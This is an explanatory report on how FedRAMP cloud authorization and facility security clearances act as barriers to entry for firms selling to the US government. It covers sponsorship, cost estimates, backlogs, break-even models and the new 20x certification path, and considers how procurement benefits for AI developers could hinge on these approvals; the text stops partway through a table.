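# FedRAMP Authorization and Facility Security Clearances as Barriers to Entry, and Their Lessons for AI Procurement

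## Two approvals that decide who can sell technology to the US government

A technology company often needs the US government's approval before it can handle government information, and two such approvals shape the market. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services, meaning computing power, storage or software that a provider runs and customers reach over a network. Federal agencies may generally put their unclassified information into a cloud service only if the service has FedRAMP's approval. A facility clearance (FCL) is the government's determination that a company is eligible for access to classified information. It applies to the company, not to a building. Both approvals protect government information, but they require a company to spend time and money before it earns anything from the work. Both have also traditionally required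 sponsorship by a government agency or, for facility clearances, by a contractor that already holds one.

Virtru, a Washington company whose software encrypts data and controls who can open it, waited 20 months for FedRAMP approval even though it had a sponsor. In his *Testimony to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee* (2019), co-founder Will Ackerly said the Federal Communications Commission wanted to use the product and was willing to take Virtru through the process. The review officially began on June 23, 2017, and final approval came on March 1, 2019. It cost roughly $1.6 million in total, which Ackerly called "a significant percentage of annual revenue" for the company, which by then had just over 120 employees. At the start, Virtru could not tell how long the process would take. Ackerly considered the firm fortunate because it was based in Washington and employed people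 who understood the government. He also testified that FedRAMP had improved Virtru's security more than any other compliance effort, and he asked Congress to make the process faster without lowering its standards. His account covers only one company, which did win approval.

### What FedRAMP approval permits

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) established FedRAMP in 2011, and the General Services Administration manages it, according to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The program was meant to assess each cloud service once and let every agency reuse the result. OMB's current policy, 2024 memorandum M-24-15, covers services that create, collect, process, store or maintain federal information on an agency's behalf. It applies only to unclassified information and excludes national security systems, according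 to FedRAMP's published scope. Agencies must obtain and maintain a FedRAMP authorization for any service within that scope, but nine agencies told GAO that they were using cloud services without one.

A service can be approved in two main ways. An agency can assess it and sign the authorization, or the FedRAMP director can sign after FedRAMP does its own assessment. OMB intended the second option partly for services with no agency sponsor, according to the authorization section of FedRAMP's copy of the memorandum. Either approval means that the agency or FedRAMP has assessed the service's security and that other agencies may presume it adequate, but it does not endorse the product.

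The more harm a failure could do, the more security a service must show. Under a federal standard called FIPS 199, agencies rate their systems Low, Moderate or High according to whether a breach would have limited, serious, or severe to catastrophic effects. FedRAMP long used the same three labels for cloud services. In 2026 it replaced Low, Moderate and High with Certification Classes B, C and D, and added Class A as an entry level below them. A provider can start in Class A and move up as agencies take an interest. Once it has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher (FedRAMP, 2026).

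### Why each agency still makes its own decision

Before an agency can use a FedRAMP-approved service, it must issue an authority to operate (ATO), the decision in which one of its senior officials formally accepts the risk of using a system. FedRAMP supplies the evidence for that decision. Under the U.S. Code, the assessment in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate" for an agency's ATO, but the agency remains legally responsible for security. It can set the presumption aside if it has a demonstrable need for more protection or finds the package wholly or substantially deficient.

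The two decisions are easy to confuse because both were long called "authorization". FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people, inside and outside government, mistook a FedRAMP authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across all agencies. FedRAMP's new rules, in effect since July 4, 2026, therefore call its finding a "certification". "Authorization" is still the correct term for approvals before that date.

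A provider with FedRAMP approval can pursue agency business, but it must still persuade each new agency to sign. How much work that takes depends on whether the agency relies on the existing package or starts over. Ackerly asked for "real reuse" of evidence in 2019. Five years later, the Defense Innovation Board, which gives independent advice to the Secretary of Defense and other department leaders, was still urging the Defense Department to accept ATOs across its own offices so that officials would stop putting companies through repetitive reviews (*Lowering Barriers to Innovation*, 2024).

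### What a facility clearance permits

Government information falls into three broad groups. Some is unclassified and needs little protection. Some, such as taxpayer records, is unclassified, but law or policy requires agencies and contractors to protect it. The government calls this controlled unclassified information (CUI). The rest is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its release could damage national security. A person needs a security clearance to be eligible for classified information, and must also have a "need to know" the specific material, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Security Clearance Process*.

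A company needs its own clearance before it or its employees may have access to classified information, under *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the Code of Federal Regulations. For most contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) processes and issues these clearances and monitors the companies that hold them, according to DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI*. Among other things, DCSA examines foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI).

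Under the regulation, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, based on the company's need for classified access to do legitimate government work. Once cleared, the company needs a separate approval of its ability to safeguard classified material before it can keep any on its premises, so it may still have nowhere to do the work.

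A facility clearance and FedRAMP approval cannot substitute for each other. FedRAMP assesses one cloud service for unclassified use, while DCSA assesses a company, including the people who run and own it. A firm that wants to offer agencies an ordinary cloud product and also do classified work needs both approvals.

### Which sales need neither

Many sales need no clearance because they involve nothing classified, and many of these also fall outside FedRAMP. If an agency installs a vendor's software in its own portion of a commercial cloud, FedRAMP's requirements apply to the cloud but not the software. FedRAMP also excludes search engines and social media accounts that agencies use under their own policies.

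Whether FedRAMP covers a product depends on how an agency uses it. Under FedRAMP's guidance to agencies, a public AI chatbot is out of scope if employees enter only public or non-sensitive information. An AI coding assistant is out of scope when developers use it on public code, but in scope when they use it on a private repository with strictly controlled access. Only the agency can make this determination, so a vendor can guess the outcome but cannot rely on it when planning.

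A firm without FedRAMP approval can sometimes still bid. OMB lets agencies make approval a condition of winning a contract only if enough vendors have it to allow effective competition, or if an exception to the competition rules applies. This safeguard protects some competition, but a market with four large approved vendors could satisfy it even if every small vendor were excluded.

### When a requirement becomes an entry barrier

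Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about what counts as a barrier to entry, and the definition affects whether these approvals qualify. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) traces the dispute to two definitions. Joe Bain defined a barrier as an advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above competitive levels without attracting new firms. George Stigler defined it more narrowly, as a cost that newcomers must bear and firms already in the industry do not. If an established cloud provider once paid for the same security review that a newcomer faces today, the review is not a barrier under Stigler's definition, though it may well be one under Bain's.

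For judging a government requirement, Stigler's test misses too much. Richard Schmalensee, an economist at MIT, showed why with a small model in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (2004). Let demand be Q = 1 − P, where P is the price and Q the quantity sold, and let production itself cost nothing. One firm already serves the market. Each newcomer must pay a fee F that it can never recover, and after entry all the firms choose how much to sell. Then N newcomers can enter profitably only if

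F < 1/(N + 2)².

A single newcomer can cover a fee of up to 1/9, and two newcomers can each cover up to 1/16. At a fee of 0.12, just above 1/9, nobody enters and the incumbent keeps the market to itself. The fee the incumbent paid in the past doesn't affect a newcomer's decision, even if it was the same amount, because that money is already spent.

A fixed cost weighs more on a firm with few sales. If approval cost Virtru's figure of $1.6 million, a firm that expects $2 million in federal sales would spend 80 cents of every dollar on it, while a firm that expects $200 million would spend less than one cent. Actual costs vary. The estimates that GAO collected ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because agencies and providers counted costs in different ways.

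Some disadvantages fall only, or almost only, on newcomers. A newcomer has to find an agency sponsor and cleared staff, while an established contractor has agency customers who might sponsor its next product and, often, staff who already hold clearances. A rule that applies to everyone can also exclude some types of firm. In a note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005), the US government gave the example of states that proposed to let only lawyers supervise real estate closings. Lawyers also bore the cost of a license, but they needed one anyway, and the effect was to shut out cheaper providers who handled only closings.

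US courts have mostly settled on a broad, practical definition of an entry barrier, closer to Bain's. It covers any condition that makes entry slower or more costly and so weakens the competition that established sellers face. FedRAMP or a facility clearance can meet this definition and still be worth having if the added security outweighs the lost competition.

### Four ways an approval keeps firms out

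Fixed cost is the most visible barrier to entry. It includes the assessment, the engineering to meet the requirements and, for some classified work, access to a secure room. Ackerly reported that the annual reassessments cost almost as much as the original, which many firms don't realize when they begin.

Delay does separate damage because incumbents keep selling while the newcomer waits. McAfee and Mialon count a cost that only postpones entry as a barrier for antitrust purposes, even if incumbents once bore it too. They draw on a classification they had published with Michael Williams in *What is a barrier to entry?* (2004). The US merger guidelines of that period generally treated entry as timely only if it would happen within two years. Virtru's 20 months would just meet that test, but the figure counts only from the start of the formal review, and agencies had first approached the company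 in 2015.

Newcomers depend on sponsors who have limited reasons to help them. A sponsoring agency spends its own staff time on a FedRAMP review, and every other agency can then reuse the result. One would expect this to lead to too little sponsorship, and the reports are consistent with that. Providers told GAO that sponsors were hard to find, and agencies told GAO that they lacked the money and staff to act as one. FedRAMP (2025) reprinted a public comment alleging that several agencies sponsor none of the cloud services they use.

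The problem is closer to circular for clearances. A company needs a classified requirement to get a sponsor, but it may need to hear classified details to learn what the requirement is. The Defense Department has acknowledged this problem. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, announced that it would sponsor temporary clearances for selected startups before they win major contracts, so they can join classified conversations about what the forces need. DefenseScoop reported the plan in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (2026).

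Uncertainty about the outcome makes the other three worse. A firm that knew it would pay $1.6 million and wait 20 months could decide whether the federal market was worth it, but a firm that knows neither figure, and can't get its money back if the sponsor loses interest, has good reason to wait. McAfee and Mialon explain that unrecoverable costs and uncertainty can together delay entry even when neither would stop a firm by itself. Sponsors do drop out, and in the summer of 2026 FedRAMP announced a temporary path for providers under the heading "Lost Sponsor". For clearances, *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post by Ashley Jones on a job board for cleared workers, quotes DCSA as "unable to provide a timeline".

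These barriers are not absolute. By FedRAMP's own count (2018), more than 30 percent of its providers were small businesses, although the federal definition of "small" is generous and the figure leaves out firms that never tried. Approval can even help newcomers, though only those that can afford to obtain it. The small firms that FedRAMP interviewed valued it as a way to compete on equal terms when agencies required it in a bid. This is plausible, since buyers of critical products often avoid suppliers without a track record, and a government-backed assessment can partly substitute for one.

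### Two proposed benefits for AI developers

The government could reserve two benefits for AI developers that meet conditions on the safety of their systems or the security of their operations. One is a procurement preference, an advantage in winning government contracts, such as a price adjustment, extra points in the evaluation or a competition open only to qualifying firms. The other is classified cooperation, in which the government and developers exchange classified information about threats or test AI systems together in classified settings. A preference is worth little to a developer whose service agencies are not allowed to use, and classified cooperation is normally closed to a company without a clearance, so both benefits would depend on the approvals described here or on similar ones. They could therefore end up rewarding size and existing government contacts as well as safety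 or security. For example, a small developer with strong safeguards could fail to qualify because no agency will sponsor it.

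## Getting a cloud service through the traditional FedRAMP process

FedRAMP's traditional review relies largely on written documents. A cloud provider describes how it meets each required safeguard, called a control, and pays an outside firm to test whether the description is accurate. A federal official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP calls the latest version of this process the Rev5 path, after the fifth revision of the federal catalog of controls. *To the Cloud! The Cloudy Role of FedRAMP in IT Modernization* (2019), a House Committee on Oversight and Reform hearing, includes testimony from Douglas Barbin, whose firm Schellman assesses cloud services. He said his staff went through 300, 400 or sometimes more controls by hand and delivered the results in Word and Excel files.

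FedRAMP is replacing the Rev5 path with a process that needs no agency sponsor, and will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, according to the timetable in its *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP says existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least December 31, 2028. Most evidence on what approval costs and how long it takes comes from the Rev5 path and its predecessors.

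### Preparing the service and finding a sponsor

According to FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* (2025), a guide for cloud service providers, a provider should have a fully operational service and executives committed to the process by the time an agency agrees to take part. The provider also works out which security level it needs. Nearly 80 percent of approved services are at the Moderate level.

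Before looking for a sponsor, a provider could pay for a smaller test called a readiness assessment. An independent assessor, called a third-party assessment organization (3PAO), judged whether the service could meet federal requirements. If FedRAMP accepted the assessor's report, it listed the service as "FedRAMP Ready" in its public Marketplace, where agencies look for products. A provider could get this listing without an agency partner, but it lasted only one year, according to FedRAMP, so it could expire before the provider found a sponsor. FedRAMP accepted no new submissions for this status after July 28, 2026.

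The sponsor is the first agency to issue an ATO for the service under FedRAMP's standards. The agency's authorizing official, the senior official who will accept the risk, has to ask FedRAMP to list the service as "In Process". Support from the people who want the product is not enough, and the official often works in a different part of the agency from them. After listing, the provider has one year to obtain the sponsor's ATO or it loses the listing.

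Many firms spend heavily before they reach this point. A member of the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee, which advises the government on FedRAMP, complained in 2024 that providers faced huge upfront costs for consultants, assessors and separate government versions of their products, often with no initial investment from an agency. The complaint is one member's note in a draft of the committee's *2024 FedRAMP Recommendations to the GSA Administrator*, not a committee finding.

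When an agency does agree, it holds a kickoff meeting with the provider. They discuss which parts of the service the review will cover, how data moves through the service, which security gaps the provider already knows about, and how the agency will reach its decision.

### Writing the security plan and testing the service

The main document is the system security plan, which defines the boundary of the service and explains how the provider implements each control. FedRAMP advises providers to assign at least a technical writer, a technical expert and a project manager to the work. It also recommends finishing the documents one at a time, with the agency commenting on each, because a mistake in the security plan can otherwise force the assessor to repeat tests.

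While writing the plan, providers often discover that they need engineering work that costs more than the plan itself. Eight of the providers that GAO surveyed for its January 2024 report, including three small businesses, said that changing their services to comply was costly and slow. Several had built their products for commercial customers. Two had to change how they encrypted data, because FedRAMP accepts only encryption modules validated under a federal standard. Four said they had to run functions such as vulnerability management twice, once for commercial customers and once in a separate government environment. The service must also run on infrastructure that FedRAMP has already authorized, or the provider must put its own infrastructure through the review.

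The independent assessor then writes a test plan, tests the service, reports its findings and recommends whether to approve it. The provider normally chooses and pays the assessor, although an agency may use its own independent team. The provider cannot change the service during testing, which is awkward for a company that releases new software every week. Two providers told GAO that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one said a strict reading could raise its costs significantly.

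A service doesn't have to pass every test. The provider writes a plan of action and milestones, which lists each weakness the assessor found, with a plan and schedule for fixing it. Some weaknesses may remain because the service can't work without the component that causes them, and the agency has to decide whether to accept those weaknesses.

### The agency's decision and FedRAMP's review

The agency reviews the whole package and can ask for more testing. If its authorizing official accepts the risk, the official signs an ATO letter.

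A firm can lose the most at this step. By now it has paid for the engineering, the documents and the assessor, and the outcome depends on one official who has no obligation to sign. That official may not be the one who agreed to the project. One provider told GAO that high turnover among authorizing officials caused delays because each new official had to learn the case. Some of the spending may still be useful after a refusal, since better security can help the firm sell to commercial customers and another agency might take over the package. But a separate government environment has little use without a government customer.

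Many of the problems that stop providers are basic. FedRAMP lists outdated software, gaps in vulnerability scanning, badly implemented multi-factor authentication, outside services that lack their own approval, poor documentation and an inaccurately drawn service boundary. A firm with enough money and experience can find most of these before it pays for the full assessment, while a first-time applicant is more likely to learn about them from the assessor.

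After the sponsor signs, FedRAMP reviews the package to decide whether other agencies can reuse it, taking packages in the order they arrive. Under the January 2025 playbook, its staff looked for weaknesses, sent a draft report to everyone involved, held a meeting and checked the provider's corrections before approving the service. In later instructions, FedRAMP calls this a "cursory review" that checks whether the package is complete and lists every known weakness consistently. The sponsoring agency can use the service under its own ATO during the review, but the provider has to wait for the approval that would help it sell to other agencies.

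### Monitoring after approval

The work continues after approval. Every month the provider sends its agency customers raw vulnerability scans, an updated list of weaknesses, and details of any security incidents and any significant changes it proposes. Every year it pays an independent assessor to test the service again. Each agency that uses the service must review this material itself. The sponsor does not have to monitor the service for the others, but FedRAMP requires a provider with more than one agency customer to set up a shared monitoring process.

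A provider can keep its approval after its last agency customer leaves, as long as it continues the monitoring while it looks for another agency customer. FedRAMP adds a warning to the Marketplace listing that no federal agency is overseeing the service. During this time, the provider pays the yearly cost with no federal revenue to cover it.

### The Joint Authorization Board

For most of FedRAMP's history, a provider could also apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration. Providers taking this path did not need an agency sponsor, but the Board chose whom to admit. Each provider submitted a business case, and the Board prioritized services partly by how many agencies already used them, which favored firms with existing federal customers.

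The order of the steps also differed. The readiness assessment was optional with an agency but required with the Board. The provider then paid for the full security assessment before the Board reviewed the service in detail and decided whether to go ahead. If the Board approved, it issued a provisional ATO, but each agency still made its own decision.

The Board handled only about 12 services a year. Jack Wilmer, who represented the Defense Department on the Board, told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that Board members also had to monitor every service they approved, so each approval added to their permanent workload. He acknowledged a backlog. Gerry Connolly, the congressman who chaired the hearing, had heard that some officials wanted to keep the number of approved providers small because it was easier to manage. He worried that this amounted to an artificial barrier to entry.

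Ackerly, Virtru's co-founder, still preferred the agency path. He testified that Virtru would have found the expense harder to justify without a sponsoring agency that showed how the company might earn the money back. The sponsorship requirement keeps out firms that cannot find a sponsor, but it also keeps some of them from paying for an approval that no agency wants to use.

In December 2022, Congress created the FedRAMP Board to replace the Joint Authorization Board. By October 2024 the Joint Authorization Board had been shut for nearly a year, according to FedRAMP (2025), and no replacement path was ready. Providers that had already invested in a review by the old board were stranded. In January 2025 the agency path was the only one open, so every new applicant needed an agency sponsor.

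### What approval costs

The best-known cost figures come from GAO's January 2024 report. GAO sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 providers, three of which were small businesses. It chose eight of the providers by randomly selecting services that had won or renewed an authorization between 2020 and 2022, and added five whose services were used most by agencies. GAO warned that the results cannot be generalized. The sample also excludes firms that sought authorization and failed, so the figures don't show what those firms spent.

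Eight providers gave cost estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. They totaled about $12.4 million, an average of $1.55 million, but they covered different costs. Every estimate included the assessor's fee, but four left out the provider's own labor and contractors, and only three included the cost of rebuilding infrastructure. One provider's estimate of about $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business's $3 million also covered labor, contractors and infrastructure, so these two figures don't show which firm's review was more expensive.

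The agencies' estimates have the same weakness. Five of the six estimated what they had spent on 59 sponsorships between 2020 and 2022. The sixth, the Labor Department, did not track its costs.

| Sponsoring agency | Sponsorships with an estimate | Estimated cost of each | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 | Separate time and labor rates; includes authorizing its own connected systems and yearly assessments |
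| Health and Human Services, department level | 16 | $69,000 on average | One average for all |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2 | $16,000 on average | Estimated staff and contractor time |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | $18,000 on average | One average for both |
| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 | Project and budget data; includes authorizing its own connected systems |
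| Veterans Affairs | 27 | $380,000 on average | One average for all |

Treasury's figures might be high because its reviews were more thorough, its services were more complex or it included more in its count. Dave Hinchman, the GAO director responsible for the study, told Federal News Network that most of the numbers were estimates that agencies had to piece together afterward. He thought the uncertainty itself would scare firms away.

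Other estimates of the cost disagree. In 2016 FedRAMP's director, Matt Goodrich, put the median for a provider at $2.25 million, based on interviews with four fairly similar companies, according to FedScoop's *Inside what cloud service providers spend to get FedRAMP authorized*. Coalfire, which sells FedRAMP assessments, later analyzed about 500 customer projects and reported a range of $350,000 to $865,000, according to Federal News Network's *New report tries to bust FedRAMP myths about cost, usage*. Coalfire had far more data than Goodrich, but it had a commercial interest in making the process look affordable. A provider whose product already meets most of the requirements may well pay a few hundred thousand dollars. A first-time applicant that has to rebuild its service should probably budget more than $1 million.

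Better cost data may not be available soon. GAO recommended that OMB tell agencies to track and report the cost of sponsoring an authorization. It closed that recommendation as implemented because OMB's July 2024 memorandum, M-24-15, requires agencies to report such costs. But the requirement covers only what agencies spend, and providers usually spend more.

In January 2026, FedRAMP tried to fill the gap with a proposal, *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*. FedRAMP must by law regularly review the cost of independent assessments, but it does not see the contracts between providers and assessors. The proposal would have made providers report the price, hours and dates of each assessment. FedRAMP would have denied approval to new applicants that refused and, after a grace period, revoked the approval of existing providers that refused. The reports would have covered only assessment services,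 not the engineering and staff time that made up much of the small business's $3 million.

FedRAMP dropped the plan five weeks later. Many of the thirty commenters had objected that the prices were private business information and that services differed too much for their prices to be usefully compared. Some warned that companies might falsify their reports. In *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), FedRAMP agreed that the requirement was unreasonable and accepted that it would have to rely on limited public information. The government therefore still has no systematic record of what firms spend seeking its approval.

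### Why sponsors are scarce

Agencies often want to use a cloud service without sponsoring it. The four providers that reported this problem to GAO, two of them small businesses, said agencies were keen to use their services but unwilling to pay for the extra staff or contractors needed for a first review. Five of the six agencies said they lacked the resources.

Most of the agencies that benefit from a first review did not pay for it. In April 2023 there were 300 authorized services, and the 24 largest agencies accounted for 1,478 uses of FedRAMP authorizations, counting both sponsors and later users. That is about five agency uses per service, so roughly four other agencies benefit from a typical sponsor's work.

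A cloud service can be worth approving for the government as a whole and still find no sponsor. Suppose that a first review costs an agency $380,000, the average that Veterans Affairs estimated, and that five agencies would each gain a hypothetical $150,000 from using the service. Together they would gain $750,000, almost twice the cost of the review. But any agency that sponsored the service alone would lose $230,000, so each has reason to wait for another to go first. This example ignores the smaller cost of each later agency's own review.

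Individual products also differ widely from the average of five. Anil Cheriyan, a General Services Administration official, told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform in 2019 that agencies had reused some products more than 150 times. A widely used product has many potential sponsors, and at least one may need it badly enough to pay. A specialized product from a new company may interest only two or three agencies, none of which needs it urgently.

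FedRAMP has tried to reassure agencies that sponsoring a provider takes little more work than reusing an existing authorization if the provider's documents are good, but it warns that unclear or incomplete documents can lead to more testing and repeated reviews. This gives agencies a reason to prefer experienced applicants. Four agencies told GAO that providers often arrived unprepared, and officials at Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service said they often had to guide companies through the process themselves. A small company applying for the first time is likely to need the most help. FedRAMP (2018) acknowledged that authorization takes a larger share of a small firm's resources and that its employees often cover several roles, though it added that a small firm can make decisions faster.

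A subsidy that paid the sponsor part of what other agencies save could correct the incentive. At the 2019 hearing, Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's delegate to Congress, suggested giving agencies incentives to sponsor cloud services, Federal Times reported. FedRAMP eventually chose to make sponsors unnecessary instead.

### Virtru's 20 months and the 2024 backlog

Virtru had a sponsor, which many firms lack, and it still needed 20 months. When Representative Mark Meadows asked how to improve the process for small businesses, Ackerly told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that one of Virtru's biggest advantages had been a few people inside agencies who understood the product and were willing to teach the company how the process worked. Staff at the Interior Department had engaged with the company early on, before the Federal Communications Commission sponsored it.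 Ackerly said that without such advocates, Virtru might not have been able to justify going ahead.

The delay was unusual for its time, at least by official figures. Cheriyan testified at the same hearing that authorizations took five and a half to eight months on average, about half as long as before. But large companies had slow cases too. Lynn Martin of VMware, a software company that had been through the process several times, said its latest application was still unfinished after a year. A company of VMware's size can withstand such a delay more easily than one with 120 employees.

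Five years later, long waits were normal. Nearly 90 services were waiting for FedRAMP's final review in the fall of 2024, and the program's plan for the year was to complete 50. At that rate, a service at the back of the line would have waited almost two years. A member of the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee put the wait at 30 weeks from the day the sponsoring agency signed its ATO. FedRAMP later admitted that final authorizations had been taking more than a year and sometimes almost two. A new provider that managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

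FedRAMP cleared the backlog during the 2025 fiscal year. It moved nearly all its staff onto the work and completed 131 Rev5 authorizations, compared with just over 350 in the previous 13 years. In the final review, staff stopped trying to eliminate every risk and instead checked that agencies had the information they needed to make their own decisions. By the end of the year, the final review took less than 30 days. Much of the earlier delay therefore came from how FedRAMP chose to staff and conduct the review, which providers could not fix.

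### How much a firm must sell to break even

A firm deciding whether to apply has to weigh a certain expense against uncertain sales. Let F be the upfront cost, p the chance of winning approval, T the number of years in which the firm wants its money back, M the yearly cost of keeping the approval, and g the gross margin, meaning the share of each sales dollar left after the cost of delivering the service. If yearly federal sales are S, an approved service brings in gS − M a year. Over T years, allowing for the chance of failure, the firm expects pT(gS − M), and this has to be at least F. Solving for S gives the yearly sales it needs:

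S = (F/(pT) + M)/g.

This example sets F at $1.5 million, close to both Virtru's cost and the average in GAO's sample. It assumes that the firm wants to recover its money in three years, that upkeep costs $0.5 million a year and that the gross margin is 70 percent. If approval is certain, the firm needs federal sales of $1.43 million a year. If the chance of approval is 50 percent, it needs $2.14 million. The margin, the three-year period and the chance of approval are assumptions, and GAO's sample can't provide a success rate because it contains no failures.

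The evidence on upkeep costs is thin and contradictory. Ackerly told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that Virtru's yearly cost might be $150,000 to $200,000, though he said he would have to double-check. He also wrote that a yearly reassessment cost almost as much as the original, which fits this figure only if he meant the original assessment alone and not the full $1.6 million. ExecutiveGov's *Matt Goodrich Unveils FedRAMP Authorization Baseline Cost Analysis* reported that Goodrich's 2016 analysis of four providers put monitoring at $1 million a year. The assumed $0.5 million lies between the two estimates, and neither source is strong enough to support a more precise figure.

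| Yearly upkeep | Yearly sales needed if approval is certain | Yearly sales needed if the chance is one in two |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | $1.00 million | $1.71 million |
| $0.5 million | $1.43 million | $2.14 million |
| $1.0 million | $2.14 million | $2.86 million |

Doubling upkeep from $0.5 million to $1 million raises the sales target by the same amount as cutting the chance of approval from 100% to 50%. Firms that treat FedRAMP as a one-time expense, as Ackerly said many do, can therefore badly misjudge whether to seek authorization.

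The formula counts the payback period from approval, which makes a slow process look better than it is. Suppose instead that investors want their money back within three years of the firm's application, and that approval takes 20 months, as it did for Virtru. That leaves only 16 months of sales. With upkeep at $0.5 million, the firm now needs yearly sales of $2.32 million if approval is certain and $3.93 million if the chance of approval is one in two. The two to three years that new providers faced in 2024 would leave a year or less for sales.

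## Getting FedRAMP certification without an agency sponsor

Since August 2026, most cloud providers have been able to apply for FedRAMP certification without an agency sponsor. They apply directly to FedRAMP through the 20x path, which replaces most of the long written descriptions with automated measurements of how the service is working. FedRAMP reviews the evidence itself and issues what it calls a program certification. Sponsorship was the barrier firms could do least about, because it depended on an agency's budget. Firms must still pay for engineering and assessment, and they must still persuade each agency.

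### From the 2022 law to the 20x path

Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act. The Act called for a standard, reusable approach to assessing cloud services across government and required OMB to issue guidance that agencies must follow, according to FedRAMP's *Timeline*. OMB issued that guidance, memorandum M-24-15, in July 2024. In it, OMB rescinded the earlier policy and told FedRAMP to expand its Marketplace quickly, create new ways to get approval and automate more of the work.

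The General Services Administration announced 20x in March 2025. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) describes 20x as a redesign that the Act and the memorandum required. Those documents set the goals, but FedRAMP developed the method itself, in public and in stages. It could presumably change the method again without a new law, which matters to a firm deciding how much to build around the current one.

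A shrinking budget also pushed FedRAMP toward automation. It had used up temporary funding from the American Rescue Plan, a 2021 spending law, just as it had to build a path without sponsors from scratch. FedRAMP also said its old requirements had forced providers to build separate government versions of their products, which were often worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a government version.

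### What a provider has to prove

The 20x path is built around Key Security Indicators, short statements of a security result that the provider must achieve and keep checking. The table compares two requirements for how people sign in, a Rev5 control from FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication* and the closest indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026).

| | Rev5 control IA-02 | 20x indicator KSI-IAM-APM |
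|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Identify each user individually and link that identity to the processes acting for the user. Multi-factor authentication must resist phishing. | Let users sign in securely without passwords where feasible. Otherwise, require strong passwords and multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. |
| Coverage | One control | 17 related Rev5 controls and enhancements |
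| Main evidence | A written description, which an assessor tests | Repeated automated checks and their results, which an assessor reviews |

The two requirements overlap heavily and differ more in the evidence they call for. For an earlier version of the sign-in indicator, myctrl.tools' *Enforcing Phishing-Resistant MFA* describes software that checks whether the sign-in rule is in force in a company's identity system. The software also tracks how many users have moved from weaker methods, such as codes sent by text message, to stronger ones, such as security keys. If an engineer creates an administrator account and forgets to apply the rule, the written description still looks correct, but an automated check that covers every account should find the mistake the next time it runs.

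Under the certification rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June, a provider seeking Class C, the successor to Moderate, must have at least two automated methods of checking each indicator and supply at least six months of results. A provider that hasn't collected results for that long can still apply if it has the checks in place and agrees to keep a record of the results. The provider submits much of the package as machine-readable data and includes an explanation of its security decisions and a sample of the reports it will send to agencies.

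The evidence also has to be recent. The provider must have checked the whole package within the previous seven days, and for Class B or higher, an independent assessor must have finished testing within the previous three months. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, the assessor needs to review only what has changed. After nine months, a partial review is no longer allowed, so a firm that falls behind schedule may have to pay for a second full assessment.

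Some indicators are much harder to measure than sign-in. One requires the provider to keep reviewing and demonstrating executive support for its security goals. It isn't clear how a provider would automate two checks of executive support, and it may end up automating a record of meetings.

### The pilots of 2025 and 2026

FedRAMP tested the approach at the Low level first, in a pilot called Phase 1 that was open to any provider. It received 26 complete submissions between May 30 and August 18, 2025, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The first approvals came in late July. Demand was higher than expected, and FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 submissions before the phase ended in September. FedRAMP's timeline lists an initial 12 approvals, while its fiscal year report lists 13.

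There were a record 144 FedRAMP authorizations that fiscal year, but 131 came through the Rev5 path as FedRAMP cleared its backlog. The other 13, about 9 percent, were the pilot approvals.

Makers of compliance software submitted more Phase 1 entries than any other type of company. FedRAMP says that removing the sponsor requirement made it possible for them to apply, which suggests that the old rule kept out a whole category of product. But these firms are unusually well suited to 20x because they sell automated security evidence. A small firm that makes scheduling software, for example, would probably find 20x harder.

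Phase 2 tested the Moderate level from November 2025 to March 2026. FedRAMP limited entry to firms that had passed Phase 1, AI services it had prioritized, and products it considered critical, such as compliance tools. The first group included Paramify, which makes a compliance tool (FedRAMP, 2025). FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions. It approved the first providers on March 6, 2026, and six more by April 27 (FedRAMP, 2026). Its timeline gives an initial total of eight.

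FedRAMP was still reviewing other submissions when it published the counts of 12 out of 26 and eight out of 14, so they are not pass rates. The Phase 2 entrants were also a selected group. The pilots do show that providers could meet the new requirements at both levels, though not always smoothly. FedRAMP called some Phase 1 submissions extremely good and others "terribly confusing", and assessors in Phase 2 were unsure how deeply they had to test.

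Taking part in Phase 1 also meant extra work, because firms that passed had up to 12 months to adopt the Phase 2 standards (FedRAMP, 2025).

### The rules that opened 20x to the public

FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 24, 2026. Providers could adopt them from July 4. They become mandatory on January 1, 2027, although existing services get some time to adjust. FedRAMP plans to keep them in force until the end of 2028. The table gives the 20x requirements for each class, with opening dates from FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*.

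| Class | Opened | Independent assessment | Automated checks for each indicator | Past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
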